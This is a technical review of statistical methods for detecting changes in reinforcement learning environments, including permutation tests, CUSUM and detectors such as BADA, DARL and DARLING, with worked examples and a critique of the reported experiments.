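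In *DOMIC*, Kang and Seo (2026) present a method for detecting when the relationship between two series changes. They tested block shuffling on unchanged series of 600 points with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours. Shuffling single points gave false alarms in 24.5% of tests at the 5% level, while shuffling blocks of 20 or 50 points brought the rate close to 5%. They set the block length at five times the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. That factor is 4 in the two rooms, so the blocks should be 20 steps long, which lowers the false alarm rate from a third to about 6%. The rate stays slightly above 5% because shuffling still breaks the links between neighbouring blocks.

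The block length is best chosen from the reference period. When Kang and Seo set the length automatically from the data under test, the false alarm rate in one setting was 9%, compared with 6.5% for lengths fixed in advance.

Blocks that are shuffled together also have to be alike. If a warehouse robot is busy by day and idle at night, shuffling daytime blocks with night-time blocks would create windows that mix the two in proportions that never occur. The operator can instead shuffle daytime blocks only with each other. On hourly weather records, shuffling only blocks from the same season reduced the rate of alarms at randomly chosen dates from 9.7% to 5.4%.

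Shuffling larger units leaves fewer arrangements. With three episodes in each window, there are only 20 ways to divide the six, and swapping the two windows gives the same Wasserstein distance, so p cannot fall below 0.1. With four episodes in each, it can fall to 0.03. Even a valid test can miss changes in a correlated log, because the log contains little evidence. In the series with correlated neighbours, Kang and Seo's block test detected a moderate change in 7% of trials, which was no higher than its false-alarm rate. The invalid test would have rejected more often, but its alarms would have been weak evidence of a change.

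### Testing again and again

A monitor tests repeatedly. If nothing changes, 1,000 tests at the 5% level give about 50 false alarms. At one test a minute, that is three false alarms an hour, and people soon learn to ignore the alarm.

Dividing the level by the number of tests keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. With 1,000 tests, an alarm then requires a p-value of at most 0.00005. A test with m shuffles cannot produce a p-value smaller than 1/(m + 1), so each test needs at least 19,999 shuffles. The correction is also too strict when successive windows overlap, because their tests share most of their data and their false alarms tend to occur together.

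Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by simulating the whole monitoring routine. They draw complete episodes at random from the reference data and join them into an artificial run in which nothing changes. They then apply every test the real monitor would perform and record the smallest p-value. After many such runs, they set the alarm threshold at the value that only 5% of these smallest p-values fall below. The threshold needs no separate correction for overlaps or for correlations within episodes, because the simulated runs contain the same ones as real runs.

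The HalfCheetah experiments ran 40 tests per episode for each of two window lengths, a total of 4,000 tests per statistic in a 50-episode run. The chance of any false alarm in such a run was still close to the intended 5%, or roughly one false alarm per 1,000 episodes. The calculation took about half an hour for each task and statistic and is needed only once, before the agent is deployed.

Their procedure accepts any statistic, so an operator could use a distance between state-visitation distributions instead of their reward-based statistics. This would take longer, since each simulated test would need its own Wasserstein distance or KL estimate. The procedure also needs enough normal episodes to represent ordinary variation. They recorded 10,000 for HalfCheetah, though 300 gave reasonable results.

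### CUSUM and the shortest possible delay

A window forgets everything older than its first step. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead. It dates from the 1950s, and Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its usual form:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ_n),

where ℓ_n is the logarithm of the probability of the latest observation after the change divided by its probability before. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long normal period from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to cancel.

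In the two rooms, the observation is the agent's next room, given its current one. Leaving A is three times as likely on the warped floor, so each departure adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 to W. Each step the agent stays in A adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. Steps that start in B add nothing, since the chance of leaving B has not changed. If W starts at 0 and the agent leaves A, comes back, stays for one step and leaves again, W rises to 1.10, falls to 0.85 and then rises to 1.95. Before the change, W tends to fall by 0.087 per step and keeps returning to zero. Afterwards it rises by 0.077 per step on average.

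Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a series whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 steps later. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at step 112.

No method can do much better than CUSUM when false alarms must be rare. As *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts, Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that for independent observations the best achievable delay, in the worst case, is roughly

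ln(mean time between false alarms) / I,

where I is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. Tze Leung Lai extended the result to dependent observations in 1998. I is then a KL rate, the average of ℓ_n per step after the change, with each observation's probability conditioned on the past.

For the warped floor, the agent spends half its time in A, and each step from there contributes 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.154 nats on average, so the rate is 0.077 nats per step. If the operator accepts a false alarm every 1,000 steps on average, the delay is about ln(1,000)/0.077, or 90 steps. This applies when the operator knows both regimes exactly and observes only the rooms. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, reducing them to one per million steps only doubles the delay, to about 180 steps.

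The KL divergence between the visitation distributions, 0.144 nats, cannot replace the rate because successive states are not independent. Using it would wrongly give 48 steps. A CUSUM built on visits alone would add 0.69 for every step spent in B, although once the agent is there, staying is equally likely under both regimes. Ten steps in a row in B would reach the threshold of ln(1,000) = 6.9. In the unchanged environment, a run that long occurs about every 330 steps, so false alarms would come at least three times as often as planned.

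Recording the actions shortens the delay to about 65 steps, because the operator can then compare the chance of each move given both the room and the action. This raises the rate to 0.106 nats, the dynamics term calculated earlier for the warped floor.

The policy matters even more. An agent that always picks "stay" in A would reveal the warped floor in about 56 steps, but one that always picks "go" would take about 280, because it spends less time in A and the fault affects "go" less. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) identifies this dependence on the policy. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, point out that the policy that earns the most reward may not detect a change fastest. In a stock-control problem, keeping the warehouse full was best for detection. Holding that much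 stock permanently would be costly, so they use two thresholds. When the running total passes the lower one, the agent switches to the policy best for detection until it is clear whether a change has occurred.

Few operators know the new regime in advance. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* estimates it from the most recent w samples, and its detection delay still approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rare. The method cannot start until it has w samples. For high-dimensional states, Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, avoid computing the probability of the next state by learning how its logarithm changes as that state varies.

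*Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (Chen, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses a CUSUM that, unlike both of these methods, does not model how the data behave. It accumulates the maximum mean discrepancy between samples, so it is the closest sequential counterpart to comparing visited states. If the dependence between distant samples fades fast enough, the mean time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold and the detection delay grows linearly, the same orders of growth as for independent data. The guarantee omits the constants, so it cannot be used to calculate a figure like the 90 steps above.

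### Changes that arrive slowly

Environmental change can be slow. Floors, for example, usually warp over months. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes abrupt change from two slower kinds. In incremental change, the distribution moves smoothly, as when a joint stiffens. In gradual change, the data switch between an old and a new distribution, and the new one becomes more common, as when a leaking roof wets the floor on more and more days. The paper also describes recurring change, in which an old distribution returns with the seasons.

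A moving reference can miss slow change. Suppose the chance of leaving A rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.3 over 100,000 steps, and the operator compares adjacent windows of 1,000 steps. The share of time spent in A differs between neighbouring windows by at most 0.004, a tenth of the standard error, so every comparison looks normal even though the share falls from 0.75 to 0.5 over the whole period.

With a fixed reference, the differences add up. Under the three-standard-error rule, a 1,000-step window would typically raise the alarm after about 25,000 steps, when the chance of leaving A has reached 0.15. But harmless drift also adds up. If the reference covers only January, a robot that takes a different route in summer will eventually trigger the alarm, so the reference should span a full cycle of any change the operator expects to recur.

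A moving reference separated from the current window by a gap is a compromise. If the two windows in the example are 50,000 steps apart, the share of A falls by 0.15 between them during the first half of the drift, which is almost four standard errors. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021), which covers changes in business procedures, describes a detector that uses such a gap. The detector has trouble distinguishing kinds of change, and it reports sudden changes as gradual when the data contain only sudden ones.

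CUSUM also has difficulty with slow change, because its log ratio assumes a particular new regime. A statistic tuned to the fully warped floor, where the chance of leaving A is 0.3, tends to fall until the actual chance passes 0.19, which takes about 43,000 steps in the example. One tuned to 0.15 begins to rise after 12,000 steps, but if the floor warps fully overnight, it takes about 170 steps to raise the alarm, compared with 90 for the first. An operator who worries about both slow and sudden change can run both versions, with slightly higher thresholds to allow for the extra false alarms.

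## Experiments with detectors based on states and behaviour

Experiments with two 2024 detectors, both from a group at the University of Technology Sydney, tested much of this procedure. *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* presents BADA, which compares embedded sequences of states, actions and rewards by Wasserstein distance. The other detector, DARL, compares visited states by maximum mean discrepancy and also monitors the agent's neural network for sudden changes. Liu's doctoral thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2024), describes both. Neither detector measures KL divergence or Wasserstein distance between plain visitation distributions, so their results are only indirect evidence about that comparison.

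### BADA: comparing behaviour between epochs

BADA stands for Behavior-Aware Detection and Adaptation. It runs while the agent is training. In each epoch the agent collects experience with its current policy, and BADA then takes three steps:

1. A small neural network turns the epoch's sequences of states, actions and rewards into points in an embedding space.
2. BADA estimates the Wasserstein distance between these points and those of the previous epoch, using the dual form.
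3. A permutation test gives a p-value, and BADA declares a change if this is no higher than a chosen level.

The algorithm sets up the embedding network at the start and has no step that updates it, so encoder drift should not cause alarms.

The group chose sequences because different behaviours can end in the same state. For example, the unlocked door in the section on embeddings altered individual runs but left the pooled visits unchanged. But BADA's sequences also contain rewards, and none of the experiments leaves them out, so the results cannot show how much of BADA's accuracy comes from the states.

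BADA also changes how the agent learns. In normal training, the agent maximises its reward minus the Wasserstein distance between its new behaviour and that of the previous epoch. This penalty keeps successive epochs similar, which probably reduces false alarms caused by learning. After an alarm, BADA adds a bonus for moving away from the behaviour that preceded it, weighted by the distance measured at the alarm, so a larger change gives the agent a stronger incentive to move away. The permutation test does not depend on the scale of the embedding, but the bonus does. Doubling the scale doubles both the weight and the distance, which makes the bonus four times as large. A false alarm could also cause another, because the bonus drives the agent away from behaviour that still works, and the next epoch may then look like another change.

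The experiments use ViZDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom in which the agent sees only the screen. The group altered four scenarios by hand during training:

- In "basic", the agent shoots a monster in a room. The altered room is darker and has different textures.
- In "health gathering", the agent collects medical kits to survive on an acid floor. The altered version has different textures on the kits and walls.
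- In "deadly corridor", the agent runs past shooting monsters to reach a vest. The altered corridor has fewer monsters.
- In "defend the line", the agent faces monsters along the opposite wall of a rectangular room. The altered version puts it in the centre of a round room with monsters on all sides.

The group measured accuracy by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of changes found). It equals

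2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed changes),

so a score of 1 means that the detector found every change and raised no false alarm. The table gives averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Scenario | BADA | Same kind of test with KL | Best other rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| Health gathering | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.50 ± 0.26 | 0.56 ± 0.27 |
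| Deadly corridor | 0.78 ± 0.16 | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0.67 ± 0.21 |
| Defend the line | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.26 | 0.72 ± 0.11 |

Of the other detectors, a weighted version of maximum mean discrepancy did best in "health gathering", and one that monitors rewards did best in the other three scenarios.

BADA had the highest average in all four scenarios, but its lead varied. If the figures after ± are standard deviations, its lead over KL in "deadly corridor" is only about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain it. In the other three scenarios the lead is more than four standard errors. According to Liu, the score in "deadly corridor" was low because removing a few monsters affects behaviour less immediately than dimming the lights.

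BADA's two best scores come from scenarios that changed only the world's appearance. Darker rooms and new textures do not change the transition probabilities, and they affect the agent's behaviour only through what it sees. If BADA's sequences contain the screen images, as the set-up implies, dimming the lights would move the embedded points even if the agent acted exactly as before, so BADA may not have needed a change in behaviour. "Deadly corridor" and "defend the line" more closely resemble physical changes such as a worn joint or a warped floor, and BADA scored 0.78 and 0.86 on them.

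The group also varied the number of changes per run in the "basic" scenario.

| Changes per run | BADA | Same kind of test with KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 ± 0.12 | 0.52 ± 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.78 ± 0.16 | 0.49 ± 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.56 ± 0.20 | 0.43 ± 0.09 |

A detector that found five of nine changes and raised four false alarms would score 0.56. The group suggests that the decline occurs because the policy may not converge between changes, which leaves the agent's behaviour erratic. This is plausible, since BADA relies on stable behaviour between changes. An agent that learns slowly would presumably cause the same problem with fewer changes.

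### Wasserstein distance against KL divergence

These scores are the most direct experimental comparison of the two measures in this setting, and Wasserstein distance performs better. The paper attributes KL's weaker results to sparse data and non-overlapping distributions. In its two-dimensional plot of the embedded behaviour, behaviour from before and after a change forms separate clusters.

However, a lack of overlap need not weaken a permutation test. If the two epochs have no behaviour in common and the test uses the nearest-neighbour estimate of KL, the estimate is large for the original windows and small once shuffling mixes them, so the test raises the alarm. If the test instead computes KL from ratios of raw empirical frequencies, the estimate is infinite for the original windows and for every shuffle, because points in a continuous embedding almost never repeat. The p-value is then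 1, and the test never raises an alarm.

The KL test in the experiments did raise correct alarms, so it cannot have worked in quite this way. But Liu does not specify the estimator, and the low scores may reflect a poor choice of estimator as much as a weakness of KL. The KL results for "health gathering" and "defend the line" are both 0.50 ± 0.26, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The thesis contains a second comparison, in a later detector called FDA (Functional Detection and Adaptation). FDA measures how surprising the newly visited states are to the agent. At each of these states, it approximates the policy network's predictions by a Gaussian and computes the Wasserstein-2 distance to the predictions of a reference network, which the group had trained on random environments. A statistical test then compares the average distance in the current epoch with that in the previous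 one. The experiments used three ViZDoom scenarios with two changes each, and an alarm counted as correct if it came within five epochs of a change.

| Scenario | FDA, with Wasserstein distance | Rival that measures surprise with KL |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.75 ± 0.30 | 0.44 ± 0.29 |
| Deadly corridor | 0.69 ± 0.18 | 0.38 ± 0.13 |
| Defend the line | 0.73 ± 0.13 | 0.51 ± 0.24 |

Non-overlapping distributions, which Liu again blames, cannot explain this result, because Gaussians have positive density everywhere and the KL divergence between two of them is finite unless one has no spread. A more likely reason is that KL depends strongly on the spread of the two Gaussians, as in the earlier example of adding noise to the arm's resting positions, whereas the Wasserstein distance between Gaussians of equal spread depends only on their means. Small errors in a network's estimated confidence could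 therefore obscure the KL signal.

FDA compares distributions of network outputs, not visited states, so it provides little evidence for using either measure on visitation distributions. It also seems less accurate than BADA. With two, four and nine changes in "basic", FDA scored 0.75, 0.63 and 0.53. The thesis does not compare the two detectors directly, but its tables give identical scores for three other detectors tested against both, which suggests the numbers are comparable.

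### DARL: visited states and changes in the network

DARL (Detection-Adaptation RL) comes closer to comparing visitation distributions. It has one test for the visited states and another for the policy network, and it declares a change only if both respond within a short time, such as three episodes.

The state test uses the maximum mean discrepancy. To calculate it, take the average similarity between two states from the same window, add the results for both windows, and subtract twice the average similarity between states from different windows. For the two rooms, let the similarity be 1 if both states are the same room and 0 otherwise. Two visits from before the floor warped match with probability 0.625, two from afterwards match with probability 0.5, and one from each period match with probability 0.5. The result is

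0.625 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.125.

For states with coordinates, DARL uses a similarity that falls smoothly towards zero as the distance between them grows. The measure therefore takes account of distance, as Wasserstein distance does, but once two groups of states are far apart, moving them further apart hardly changes it.

The network test measures how much the weights change from one update to the next. For each layer, DARL divides the size of the change by the size of the old weights and adds 1, then multiplies the results across layers. If each of two layers changes by 2%, the result is 1.02² ≈ 1.04. DARL flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average over a window of recent updates. If the values followed a normal distribution and DARL checked once per episode, this rule would produce about four false flags in 1,500 episodes.

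Liu tested DARL in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart; LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft; MiniGrid, where it finds its way through a maze; and ViZDoom. The environment changed twice in each run. The table gives the F1 scores for each test alone and for both together.

| Environment | What changed | States only | Network only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Gravity, pole mass and force | 0.57 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
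| LunarLander | Wind | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.8 |
| MiniGrid | Obstacles | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| ViZDoom | Lighting and ceiling texture | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

The combined rule clearly did better, but the scores are coarse because each run has only two changes. A detector that finds both changes scores 1 with no false alarms, 0.8 with one and 0.57 with three. The gap between LunarLander and the other environments may therefore be due to one false alarm. Liu does not report the number of runs or the spread of the scores, nearly all of which match values that a single run could produce.

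If the scores do come from single runs, a state-only score of 0.57 means that the test found both changes but also raised three false alarms. One would expect false alarms from an agent that is still learning. DARL itself raised one in one run, and Liu suggests that the agent had wandered into states it had never seen. The agent's reward dipped slightly and soon recovered.

The thesis gives detection times for two environments. The changes came at episodes 500 and 1,000.

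| Environment | DARL's delays, in episodes | Delays of a reward-based rival |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 8 and 21 | 2 and 3 |
| LunarLander | 15 and 22 | 4 and 17 |

DARL was slower than this rival method every time, and its F1 score was higher only in LunarLander, at 0.8 against 0.67. The two methods had equal scores in CartPole, MiniGrid and ViZDoom. Liu counts it as an advantage for DARL that the rival needs a threshold set by hand, but DARL's accuracy depends heavily on a setting of its own, the window length. In MiniGrid its score rose from 0 with a window of 200 to 0.8 with 800 and 1 with 1,000. In CartPole it was 0.67 with a window of 100, fell to 0.5 with 150 and reached 1 with 250. An operator who does not know when the changes occurred cannot compute these scores to choose a window length.

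DARL uses a change in the policy as supporting evidence that the environment has changed, because a learning agent's network reacts sharply when its experience suddenly changes. In the methods described earlier, which compare only visitation distributions, a changed policy is a rival explanation to rule out. An agent that discovers a better strategy in an unchanged environment may still set off both of DARL's tests by altering its weights and its state visits. DARL also can never raise an alarm if the operator freezes the policy, because the weights never change.

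If the policy were frozen, the operator could use the state test alone. Learning could no longer cause false alarms, so the test might do much better than its scores of 0.40 to 0.57. Liu did not try this experiment, which would have been the closest to a plain comparison of visited states.

### How far the evidence goes

One research group, in Sydney, designed BADA, DARL and FDA, chose the changes and ran the comparisons with rival methods. No independent replication or larger test of BADA or DARL seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* mentions a related detector from another group, Dick and colleagues, which finds and labels task changes by applying optimal-transport distances, the family that includes Wasserstein distance, to streams of experience. Later papers cite the Sydney group's approach but do not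 necessarily test it. Nguyen and Huynh, for example, say that change-point methods of this kind help only when a change shows up in the current policy's data.

The changes in the experiments were sudden, and some were very large. At the first change in CartPole, gravity roughly doubled and the pole became a hundred times heavier. At the second, both returned to normal and the force on the cart tripled. High scores on such changes are weak evidence that a detector would notice a joint stiffening over several months. BADA would probably have difficulty detecting such a gradual change, because its reference moves forward with every epoch.

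Every agent was also still training. Detecting a change is easier in one respect when the deployed policy is fixed, because the policy cannot be the cause of a difference. It may be harder in another respect, because a learning agent reacts to a change by altering its behaviour further, which may make the change easier to detect. Lee and Shim add that the BADA experiments mainly use on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data collected by the current policy. They consider it unclear how BADA would work with algorithms that reuse old data, which the BADA paper leaves to future work.

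An F1 score of 0.78 also does not distinguish missed changes from false alarms, which have very different consequences for an operator. The BADA results include no detection delays, and no runs without a change from which to estimate how often the alarm would go off in normal operation. The reward curves cannot supply this information. BADA's agents recovered faster than their rivals even when every method had the times of the changes, so part of their advantage comes from how BADA adapts rather than from its detector.

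### A citation that does not match its claim

Lee and Shim claim that KL and Wasserstein comparisons of visitation distributions measure environmental change without a transition model. To support this general claim, they cite a 2020 paper by Ciosek and colleagues, listed in their references as *Expected Eligibility Traces for Non-stationary Policy Evaluation*. Judging by that title, the paper is about a different problem, policy evaluation, which means estimating how much reward a policy will earn. An eligibility trace is a fading record of recently visited states that helps an algorithm credit them for later rewards.

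The paper's title does not mention detecting changes or comparing visitation distributions, so the citation should not count as evidence for the claim unless the paper contains such a comparison. The flow equation gives the claim a sound mathematical basis when the starting conditions and the policy are unchanged, but it cannot show how well the comparison works on real data.

Another citation in the same review of earlier work is wrong. Lee and Shim credit a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues with showing that edit distances, which count the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, can group similar behaviours. The only 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues in their reference list is the one on BADA, which uses a neural embedding and Wasserstein distance, not edit distances.

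## Detectors that watch rewards, values, transitions or sequences

A log of visited states usually also records rewards, actions and the order of events. Other detectors use these records, and some can find changes that don't affect the share of time spent in each state. The evidence for these detectors is uneven because most papers measure how much reward an agent earned after the alarms, not how many changes the detector found.

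### Rewards

*Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments* (2019) presents CRL-Unsup, which keeps a short-run and a long-run average of the reward per episode. When the short-run average minus the long-run average falls below a chosen threshold, the agent consolidates its memory before it adapts, to protect what it has learned. In one example, the averages cover 6 and 50 episodes.

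Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step in room A and nothing in room B, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The agent collects about 75 per episode before the floor warps and 50 afterwards. Six episodes after the change, the short-run average is 50 and the long-run average is 72. The gap of −22 is easy to see, since chance typically moves it by about 3. After 50 episodes both averages are 50, so the gap has closed. If the same loss were spread evenly over 1,000 episodes, the gap would never grow beyond about −0.6.

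The rule also misses changes that don't affect the average. If A's reward drops to 0.8 and B's rises to 0.6, the agent still earns 75 per episode, even though B is now much better than it was.

*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEER, a method for choosing which past experiences a learning agent should replay. DEER detects change using sequences of rewards instead of averages. It trains a small neural network to distinguish reward sequences in the latest window from those in the window just before it, then converts the network's predicted probabilities into an estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The alarm threshold is 0.5, out of a maximum of 0.69, which requires the network to give the correct window a probability of about 0.82 on geometric average.

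Each window supplies only ten sequences of 50 rewards, while the network has about 15,000 weights. As written, the formula scores the same sequences that the network trained on, so a network that memorised them would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. Duan and colleagues limit training to 50 iterations, which makes memorisation less likely. They also justify the method by assuming a fixed policy, but use it on agents that are still learning.

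DEER was tested on four simulated robots, with friction and joint damping changed halfway through training. After the largest change to HalfCheetah, DEER's agent averaged a reward of 9,856 per episode, against 8,044 for the best competing replay method. With no change, all the methods did about equally well. These figures are for the whole system, so the detector's contribution is unknown.

A learning agent's reward can change because its policy changed as well as because the environment did. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020) correct for this in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*. They take two batches of episodes collected under different policies and reweight each to estimate what a third policy would have earned. If the environment is unchanged, the two estimates should agree apart from noise. A bootstrap test compares them, and a CUSUM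 accumulates the results over time.

The third policy has to be close to both of the others, or a few episodes dominate the estimates. In a one-state test problem with no change, the false alarm rate was 4.6% with the best choice and 17% with a poor one. When the two original policies were extremely far apart, the test never raised an alarm, so it would presumably have missed real changes too. Canonaco and colleagues accept that their method finds only changes that affect performance, and argue that other changes matter less in practice. That argument is reasonable for a learning agent but not for an operator who wants to find a worn joint before performance suffers.

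### Values

*Testing stationarity and change point detection in reinforcement learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the optimal Q-function has changed. This function, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Constant transition probabilities and rewards make the optimal Q-function constant, which in turn makes the best policy constant.

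Li and colleagues considered testing the transitions themselves, but the next state has as many coordinates as the state, whereas Q is a single number. Their test has three steps:

1. For each candidate change point, estimate Q separately from the data before and after it. The algorithm starts with Q = 0. It then repeatedly fits Q(s, a) to the observed reward plus γ times the best predicted value in the next state.
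2. Average the absolute difference between the two estimates over the recorded states and actions. Multiply by the square root of (share of data before × share after), which gives less weight to candidates near the ends, and keep the largest result.
3. Multiply the prediction errors by random noise many times to find out how large that result would be by chance.

Two other versions use the largest difference between the estimates instead of the average.

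The policy that collected the data may change over time. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues say that the distribution of states may also change, because neither change affects the optimal Q-function. The test therefore deliberately ignores the signal that a comparison of visited states relies on.

They prove that the false alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the number of people or time points grows, and that the test eventually finds any fixed change in Q. The proof assumes that the best action beats the second best by a clear margin in every state, that the data cover the best actions, and that the influence of past states fades. It also assumes smoothness, and in general the conditions can hold only if the order of smoothness (roughly the number of derivatives) is more than twice the number of state coordinates. This requirement is weaker if the transitions, rewards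 and data-collecting policy are all constant when there is no change.

In simulations with one state coordinate and two actions, the test controlled false alarms and detected changes that affected only rewards or only transitions. Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones.

Li and colleagues also applied it to the Intern Health Study, in which an app sent newly qualified doctors activity suggestions in randomly chosen weeks. The state consisted of recent step counts, sleep and mood, and the reward was the average daily step count. In the first 22 weeks of data, the test detected a change among emergency doctors about six weeks before the end, signs of at least two changes among paediatricians, and none in family practice.

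Compared with a policy learned from all the data, one learned only from data after the change would have led to an estimated 129 to 168 more steps a day for the emergency doctors, but 42 to 112 fewer for the paediatricians. Li and colleagues suggest that conditions after the latest change resembled those before the earlier one, so discarding the old data was a mistake. The estimates come from the last four weeks of the original study, because nobody tried the new policies on doctors. The true dates of any changes are also unknown.

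### Transitions

The oldest detectors of this kind learn a model of each set of conditions, or context, and check which model fits the latest data. Canonaco and colleagues review several. One treats the context as a hidden state that switches at random, but the user must specify the number of contexts in advance. A later method creates new models as needed, using a rule of thumb with several settings that depend on the problem. Its successor replaced the rule with a CUSUM test, but still had to estimate the rewards and transitions of every context and worked only with finitely many states. MBCD (Alegre and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks as the models and a likelihood-ratio test to choose between them.

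*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm and keeps no model of each context. It schedules occasional probing episodes in which the agent picks every action at random. For each state, action and step of the episode, it keeps a list of the rewards received and, for each possible next state, a list with a 1 whenever the agent moved there and a 0 otherwise. A change detector monitors the average of every list, and any alarm restarts the learning algorithm and clears the lists.

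Gerogiannis and colleagues call this detector model-free, but only the learning algorithm they use with it is. The average of each list of ones and zeros estimates a transition probability, so the detector needs the many numbers that a comparison of visited states avoids. With 100 states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, there are 8,000 lists of rewards and 800,000 of transitions.

Their main theorem bounds dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy for each episode. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T episodes and N changes, the regret grows no faster than √(SAH³NT), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The guarantee requires that random actions reach every state often enough and changes are far enough apart.

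The theorem's schedule may probe too rarely for the detector to work in practice. It sets the share of episodes used for probing before the first restart at √(SAH) / (2√T ln²T). For the two rooms, with two actions, ten steps per episode and 50,000 episodes, that is one episode in 8,278, or seven in total. With the alarm threshold from the experiments, a list needs at least 14 entries before even a complete switch from 0 to 1 can trigger an alarm, so the detector could never go off if the schedule is followed literally.

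The experiments ran for 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. DARLING earned more reward than the competing methods on all ten benchmarks. Gerogiannis and colleagues say they set the probing rate according to the theorem, and that nearly all the experiments violated its assumptions. The rewards are good evidence that the system as a whole works, but weak evidence that its detectors found the changes.

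### Sequences of states

Lee and Shim treat each episode as a string with one symbol per state, and measure how many edits separate it from a reference string. Levenshtein distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. Damerau–Levenshtein distance also counts a swap of two adjacent symbols as a single edit. The routes A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D are two edits apart under Levenshtein distance and one under Damerau–Levenshtein, although they visit the same states equally often.

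Their first experiment uses a maze of 25 squares. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. They ran 1,000 episodes with a fixed policy, added random noise to the transition probabilities, and ran the episodes again. They then used a t-test to compare the average distance from the best path before and after. Four noise levels and two kinds of policy gave eight changes to detect. Three of the ten measures detected all eight, and the weakest detected five.

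The distances don't reliably indicate the size of a change. With the deterministic policy, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 without noise, and 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73 at noise levels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.2, the agent stayed closer to the best path than it had in the original maze.

The second experiment uses CartPole, with 14 small changes in gravity or pole length. Damerau similarity and a similarity based on dynamic time warping (which aligns sequences that run at different speeds) detected all 14, while plain Levenshtein distance detected eight. However, Lee and Shim trained a new network for every setting, so the policy changed along with the environment. Two networks trained under the same gravity might also balance the pole differently. A comparison of such a pair would show how much of the result comes from retraining, but the paper doesn't describe one.

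They also checked for false alarms and stress that almost none occurred. The tables give p-values for 50 comparisons without a change. One is below 0.05, where chance would produce two or three. But the 50 comparisons come from only five pairs of data sets, each analysed with ten measures, so they are weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur in long use. The t-test also treats the distances as independent, although many of them come from the same episode.

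Lee and Shim mention KL divergence and Wasserstein distance only in their review of earlier work and test neither. Both would have been easy to test in the maze, with its 25 states and fixed policy.

### Four cases compared

The table shows which of four changes each kind of detector can respond to, assuming a fixed policy and enough data. In the second change, the agent's chance of leaving each of the two rooms doubles, so its share of time in each room stays the same.

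| What the detector compares | Only the reward changes | Both rooms' exit rates double | Only the lighting changes | A shift among many continuous coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited states | No | No | Yes, if the embedding registers light | Yes, but sampling error can be large |
| Average reward | Yes, if the average falls | No | Only if performance falls | Only if the average falls |
| Reward sequences | Yes | Yes, if the rooms pay differently | Only if the agent acts differently | Only if rewards change |
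| Optimal Q-function | Yes | Yes, if the rooms pay differently | Not if its inputs ignore light | Yes, if Q changes and the estimate is good |
| Rewards and transitions for each state and action | Yes | Yes | Not if its states ignore light | Needs suitable features |
| Edit distance between state sequences | No | Usually | Yes, if the symbols register light | Depends on how states become symbols |

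The two "No" entries for a change of reward follow from the definitions, since neither detector uses rewards. The simulations by Li and colleagues support the entry for the Q-function. Duan and colleagues changed only friction and damping, so the entry for reward sequences is also based on the definition.

The entries for the doubled exit rates follow from definitions and arithmetic. If each step in A gives a reward of 1 and each step in B gives 0, the average reward stays at 0.75, but the rewards switch between 1 and 0 twice as often, and a sequence of 50 carries about 4 nats of evidence for the change. The Q-function also changes. Suppose the chance of leaving A rises by 0.1 under either action. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, starting in A instead of B used to add 2.41 to the discounted reward and now adds 1.29. If both rooms gave the same reward, neither the rewards nor the Q-function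 would change, and only the transitions and the order of the states would reveal the fault.

BADA's high scores on darker rooms and new textures suggest that a behavioural comparison can react to changes in appearance, though BADA's inputs include rewards as well as states. A detector that uses only rewards raises no alarm while the agent keeps earning its usual reward. If the new lighting causes the agent to make mistakes, its reward falls and an alarm is justified, even though the dynamics are the same.

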